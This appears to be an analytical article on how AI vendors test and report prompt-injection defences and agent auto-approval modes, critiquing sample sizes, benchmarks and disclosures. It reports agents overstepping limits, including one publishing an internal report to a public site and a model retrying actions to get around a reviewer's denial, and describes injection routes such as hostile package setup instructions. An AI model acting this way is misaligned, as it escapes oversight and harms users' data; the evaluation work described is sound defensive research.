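This research concerns training data, but repeated tactics should inflate the apparent size of a test suite in the same way. Suppose a suite has 1,000 attacks, of which 900 use one tactic and the other 100 use ten other tactics between them. If all 1,000 fail, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the attack success rate. But if attacks with the same tactic always succeed or fail together, the suite amounts to only 11 independent tests, and up to 24% of similar tactics might still work.

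Real collections contain this kind of repetition. In the competition Lambda describes, 664 of the 1,433 winning attacks (46%) used just four forms of persuasion, which together worked in 14 of the 21 scenarios. Anthropic says Gray Swan removed duplicates before it chose the 1,804 attacks for its September benchmark. That should help with near-identical texts like the 63 that Dziemian and colleagues found, but it may not remove attacks that use the same tactic in different words.

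Lambda found that about 9% of the successful attacks had an almost identical version that failed, sometimes with only one word changed. Testing a reworded attack therefore adds some information, and the effective sample size lies somewhere between the number of tactics and the number of attacks.

For the Trajectory Labs test, even the count of 72 scenarios may overstate the sample size. The attacks were all optimised against the same model, which makes repeated tactics more likely, and Anthropic doesn't say how many different tactics they included. If the 72 scenarios relied on 20 tactics, and attacks with the same tactic always failed together, the upper bound would be about 14% of tactics.

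## How vendors report these defences and what a sound report contains

Most customers learn of these results from a product announcement or the summary of a system card, where a few sentences summarize a long set of tests. Those sentences are usually accurate, but they are often about a narrower question than a customer would assume.

### Anthropic's claims and caveats in August 2026

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it said it had spent months testing whether the setting was at least as safe as an average user clicking through permission prompts. It concluded that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure. It also reported that no prompt injection attack had succeeded in an independent evaluation by Trajectory Labs, which made 720 attempts per model.

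Later in the same announcement, Anthropic cautions that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" because it relies on classification, and still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Anthropic also says the Trajectory Labs results measure the underlying model, not all the safeguards in a deployment, because the test left out the protections in both companies' browser extensions. Yet it presents the results under a heading that says auto mode reduces the risk of prompt injection, even though almost no attacks on the Claude models succeeded with the safeguards off.

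Two Anthropic employees, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, made broader claims. Willison interviewed them at a conference in July, where Wu said the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack" and that risks such as prompt injection and data exfiltration were far lower with auto mode than with the average human reviewer. After the announcement, Shihipar wrote that it should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". The trifecta is an agent's combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out.

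The announcement doesn't support the first of Wu's statements. It reports that auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands in one study and 7% of Apollo Research's attacks after hardening. Shihipar's title is also too strong, because auto mode leaves all three parts of the trifecta in place and relies on a model to judge how the agent uses them. Anthropic disclaimed any guarantee in its reply to Rehberger later that month, and that reply was much closer to the written caveats.

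Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he worries more about prompt injection than accidental damage, and asked for more independent confirmation of the injection results. For example, he wasn't sure how any version of auto mode could prevent an attack in which a third-party software package's setup instructions lead the agent to run hostile code. Such instructions look like ordinary documentation, and the user may well have asked the agent to follow them. He responded by looking harder for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

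### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command each

In Anthropic's study, paid testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands and missed the other 11%. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and the commands would never have run.

Both reviewers judged the same commands, so the comparison is strong evidence about commands of this kind. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers allowed, and the testers blocked six that auto mode allowed, a difference far too large to be chance. The testers also became less careful, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate didn't change.

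That decline is better evidence of fatigue than the 97% approval rate for permission prompts, which the announcement also reports. Most prompts concern safe commands, so a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. Anthropic also notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. This suggests that they read some requests closely, although plans may give them more to disagree with.

The study doesn't report false alarms for either reviewer, so it doesn't show how much harmless work each would have blocked. The testers may also have behaved differently from ordinary users. They had no code of their own to lose, which could have made them careless, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful.

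How much auto mode helps depends on what a user did before. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Those users would otherwise have no review at all, so they should gain more than the study suggests. The 13.6% is less relevant to a developer who reads each command or runs the agent in a sandbox that contains nothing valuable.

The study doesn't measure resistance to prompt injection. No one planted text for the agent to read, so the probe had nothing to detect and the agent had nothing to resist. The commands were also chosen to be clearly dangerous. An attacker would look for commands that seem harmless, and so would concentrate on the kind that auto mode allowed. The 89% could be much lower against such an attacker.

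### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's other comparison used real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came from account holders who had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10, one for the severity of any harm and one for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database.

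At a severity of 7 or more, 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found that the rate was also lower in auto mode at every other severity level it tested. This suggests that auto mode prevents some serious mistakes, and the evidence is useful because the sessions involved real users whom such mistakes could harm.

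But both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If, hypothetically, the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer, serious unrequested harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions. Auto mode would have the higher overall rate whenever its sessions were flagged more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic doesn't give the two flagging rates or the number of sessions behind each percentage.

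Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was still optional at the time. Those who turned it on may have had different skills or tasks from those who didn't. Assigning the mode at random would avoid this problem.

Like the tester study, this comparison provides little evidence about injection. It counts harmful actions whatever their cause, and Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the sessions contained an attack. The three internal incidents described elsewhere in the announcement all began with the agent's own decisions. In one, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A setting could halve the number of such mistakes and still be easy for an attacker to bypass.

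### What Anthropic and OpenAI put in their system cards

Anthropic's system cards contain far more detail than its announcement. The September card for Fable 5.1 reports coding, browser use and computer use separately, gives attack success rates by attempt and by scenario, and shows most results with and without safeguards. It also includes the coding test in which a stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts on Fable 5.1 without probes.

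A customer who reads only the executive summary won't learn about that test. The summary correctly says that the new model is Anthropic's most robust to date against prompt injection on the external Gray Swan benchmark. But that benchmark is a fixed set of attacks, and the card later warns that this kind of test can give a false sense of security. The new model also doesn't rank first on every other test. Without safeguards, attacks in the browser suite succeeded in 2.64% of attempts on Fable 5.1 and 0.28% on the older Sonnet 5.

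OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports two tests of indirect injection. The first uses GPT-Red, OpenAI's own automated attacker, and gives the average rate at which the model resisted, which the table converts to an attack success rate. The second is the Gray Swan benchmark, with 1,810 attacks.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, average per query | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

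On OpenAI's own test the rate fell about eighteenfold, but on the outside test it fell only about threefold. The different ways of counting may explain part of this difference. Another likely reason is that OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, which exposes them to attacks like those in the first test. For jailbreaks, OpenAI dealt with this problem by generating half of its fixed prompts with an attacker it hadn't used in training. The card doesn't describe a similar precaution for injections.

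OpenAI has become more open about such results. Its December 2025 card for GPT-5.2 described an evaluation against "known prompt injection attacks", whereas the Astra card includes the chance that an attack succeeds over repeated attempts. But the Astra card doesn't show how much OpenAI's safeguards contribute, because it gives the Gray Swan result only with safeguards enabled.

The Astra card also reports how an agent behaves after a reviewer refuses an action, which few vendors cover. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a denial by Auto-review in 5% of runs, mostly by trying a similar action, while Astra never did. OpenAI built this test after Astra had finished training, which makes it more convincing than a test the model might have been trained on.

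### What Google and Meta publish

Google's most informative figures come from research on older models. One of its automated attacks generates injections, drops the ones that fail and refines the promising ones. It requires no knowledge of how the model works. SecurityWeek reported that this attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 in an email scenario and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist injections.

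Google DeepMind (2025) summarised the same work for the public in relative terms, saying that the training had significantly improved Gemini's ability to ignore injected instructions. The attack's success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6%, which is a significant improvement, but a customer who read only the summary would probably not guess that the attack still worked more than half the time. Google did publish the result in the full paper, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*.

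Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* is unusually clear about what the simulated attacker knows. The attacker can't see the user's conversation in advance, so one planted text has to extract private information from many different conversations. But one of the attacks is improved using a probability score from the system under attack. Google makes its attacks as strong as possible because it thinks weak ones reveal little about a system's vulnerability.

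Google's product pages mostly describe the defences themselves. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* lists five layers on top of the model's training, including classifiers that scan content, the removal of suspicious links and a request for the user's confirmation. Google says it protects Workspace, its office software, by continually searching for new attacks and then improving its defences. Both approaches are sensible, but a customer can't learn from a list of layers how many attacks each one stops.

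Meta lets anyone download its Prompt Guard detector, which is a different kind of disclosure. Outsiders can't repeat Meta's private jailbreak test, but Liu and Nasr and colleagues could run the detector on injections, where it did much worse than in Meta's test. Keeping Anthropic's probes and OpenAI's reviewer private prevents outsiders from examining them in this way, but it also prevents attackers from doing so.

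### Press comparisons and outside testers

Press comparisons can help a customer find the original documents, but they go out of date quickly. In February 2026, VentureBeat compared Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenAI's for GPT-5.2 and Google's for Gemini 3. It found that only Anthropic had published attack success rates by type of work, by number of attempts, and with safeguards on and off. Google had described Gemini 3 as its most secure model yet and reported improvements over earlier models. OpenAI has since published results for repeated attempts, so the comparison no longer describes its practice.

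Later results also cast doubt on VentureBeat's conclusion that narrow, constrained work was the safest. VentureBeat based this on tests in which no attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded within 200 attempts in a coding environment, while 78.6% did when the model worked through a screen without safeguards. In September, Gray Swan's stronger attacker succeeded in most attempts on several newer Claude models in coding, while the attacker for screen-based work succeeded in fewer than 5%. The models and attackers had changed, so these results don't show that coding is the more dangerous setting, but they do show that a ranking of settings can depend on how much effort has gone into attacking each one.

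Outside testers can make vendors' results easier to compare. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had reports on 78 models by early December 2026. The company says it publishes every result, keeps its test items private so they stay out of training data, and maintains a changelog, an independence policy and a way to report errors. Publishing every result matters because a vendor that commissions several tests could otherwise announce only the best result.

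Outside testers also have their own interests. Gray Swan's latest changelog entry adds injection results for a version of the Nemotron model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so the company is also scoring a model that carries its name. PromptArmor advertises *FrontierBreach* by citing its high attack success rates against models from every provider.

### Guidance from CAISI

The US government's CAISI has treated agent security mainly as a subject for research and consultation. In January 2026 it issued a request for information on securing AI agents, VentureBeat reported. CAISI warned in the request that agents could be open to hijacking, which might harm public safety, consumer confidence and the adoption of AI. Such a request collects views from companies and researchers but doesn't require vendors to report anything.

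CAISI's more practical advice, based on its own attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is to report results for each attacker goal separately. The coding results in Anthropic's September card instead combine all successful attacks into one rate per model, so a customer can't tell how many would have leaked secrets and how many would have caused minor damage.

### The mislabelled runs

The September card also corrects earlier results. Gray Swan found that some runs labelled in Anthropic's previous system cards as having extended thinking off had actually run with it on. Anthropic had changed its API so that newer models use extended thinking by default, and Gray Swan's tests hadn't set the option explicitly. The error affected both the coding and computer-use tests.

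For some customers, it matters a great deal whether a figure was measured with thinking on or off. With the corrected settings, attacks on Opus 5 in screen-based work succeeded in 0.18% of attempts with thinking and 3.57% without it, about 20 times as often. A company that turned thinking off to save time or money could have badly underestimated its risk if it relied on a mislabelled figure. The difference was much smaller in the coding test with the earlier attacker, at 2.68% with thinking and 3.61% without it.

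No one could have found this error from the published percentages, because a rate measured under the wrong setting looks the same as a correct one. Gray Swan and Anthropic could correct it because they had records of how each test had run. Vendors should therefore publish the settings each test actually used, including any left at their defaults, and not only the ones the testers intended.

OpenAI lists corrections in a dated change log at the top of the Astra card. On 9 September it added a warning to the alignment section that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. On 22 September it revised some health results because of a misconfiguration. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, also has a change log. Correcting the original card has an advantage over correcting the error in the next model's card, because a customer may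 have read only the original.

### What a report should state

Each item below responds to a gap or a good practice in the published results.

- What the attacker knew, and how many attempts they had. For jailbreaks that unfold over several turns, OpenAI reports how success changes with the attacker's budget, and counts the model as successful only if it resists every attempt. Its GPT-Red injection result is only an average per query, which doesn't show what a persistent attacker could achieve.

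- The result with the defence off. Anthropic published the 0.09% baseline for the Trajectory Labs test, which is how readers can tell that the perfect score is weak evidence for auto mode. If a product has several safeguards, the vendor should also turn them off one at a time.

- Counts by attempt and by scenario, with confidence intervals. Anthropic's September card gives both rates for its own injection tests but no intervals, although it prints them for its tests on election questions. OpenAI likewise gives 95% intervals for fixed jailbreak prompts and quotes its injection rates without them. Intervals for injection results should allow for repeated runs of the same scenario.

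- Static and adaptive results side by side, on the same scenarios. Anthropic's September card has both kinds of result, but on different scenarios. With thinking on, single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 0.4% of the time on the fixed Gray Swan benchmark, while the stronger adaptive attacker succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts in the coding test. Readers can't tell how much of that gap comes from the attacker and how much from the scenarios. A summary that mentions the static benchmark should mention the adaptive test too.

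- The cost in false positives. The August announcement gives no false-positive rate for auto mode. The 0.4% from March describes an earlier version, before Anthropic gave the classifier more context and new rules about sharing data. The announcement does cite Gusto's 10% of sessions with a denial as evidence that auto mode doesn't slow legitimate work, but that figure mixes correct denials with mistaken ones.

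- Versions, settings and dates. Anthropic names the exact versions of Claude Code and Codex that Trajectory Labs tested, so readers can tell that the Codex result predates OpenAI's newer Auto-review.

- Who chose the test and who paid for it. Anthropic calls the Trajectory Labs evaluation independent and also says that it commissioned it. Both can be true, since Anthropic hadn't seen the scenarios. A vendor should add whether it commissioned other tests whose results it didn't publish, and whether it could have prevented publication.

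- What the test left out. Anthropic disclosed the missing browser protections in the Trajectory Labs test, but not whether any of the 72 scenarios spread an attack over several steps, as Rehberger's did.

- What users still have to do. Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes suits professional programmers. In October, however, it said auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, and noted that the published data applied only to Claude Code. Many users of those apps can't judge a technical command. VentureBeat quotes Willison as saying, of an earlier warning about Claude Cowork, that it was unfair to expect people who don't program to watch for suspicious actions.

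Reporting everything on this list would require little new testing, because vendors already have most of the missing facts, such as false-positive rates and the number of flagged sessions, or could calculate them from their records.

### Objections to fuller reporting

A vendor that publishes absolute attack success rates may fear looking worse than a rival that publishes only a relative improvement, because journalists can quote the absolute rates. In a Gray Swan test of very strong attacks, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, and the success rate rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. Rates for some competing models reached 92%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported all of these figures, but its headline also said that the model still fell to strong attacks "alarmingly often".

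Vendors reasonably fear publishing poor results, but openness also has benefits. VentureBeat led with Anthropic's worst figures, then praised the company for setting a new standard. It advised customers to ask every vendor for the same data and to count a missing answer as a risk. If customers follow that advice, withholding data will hurt vendors too. A shared outside test also makes publishing poor results less damaging, because each vendor's failures appear next to those of its competitors.

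Another objection is that worst-case tests overstate everyday risk. Anthropic raises this about Gray Swan's stronger attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* similarly notes that OpenAI's percentages measure successful attempts in test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use. Most web pages and emails contain no attack, so an agent that nearly always obeys a skilled attacker may still work safely for months.

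A sound report includes both the worst-case success rate and how often agents meet attacks. Suppose, as an invented example, that one in a million items an agent reads contains a skilled injection, and that each agent reads 50,000 items a year. If 18% of those injections succeed, which is roughly the stronger attacker's rate against Opus 5 with probes, each agent has about a 0.9% chance of being hijacked in a year. A company with 10,000 such agents should expect about 90 hijackings a year. At the earlier attacker's rate of 0.39%, it should expect about two.

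The individual user and the company rely on the same defence, but only the individual user can reasonably ignore the worst case. To judge whether they can ignore it, customers need both the defence's success rate against a strong attacker and an estimate of how common such attacks are. Vendors are well placed to supply that estimate. Anthropic's probes already scan tool results in ordinary use, so Anthropic could publish how often they flag one and how many of those flags are false alarms. The resulting count of attacks would be a minimum, because it would leave out those the probes miss.
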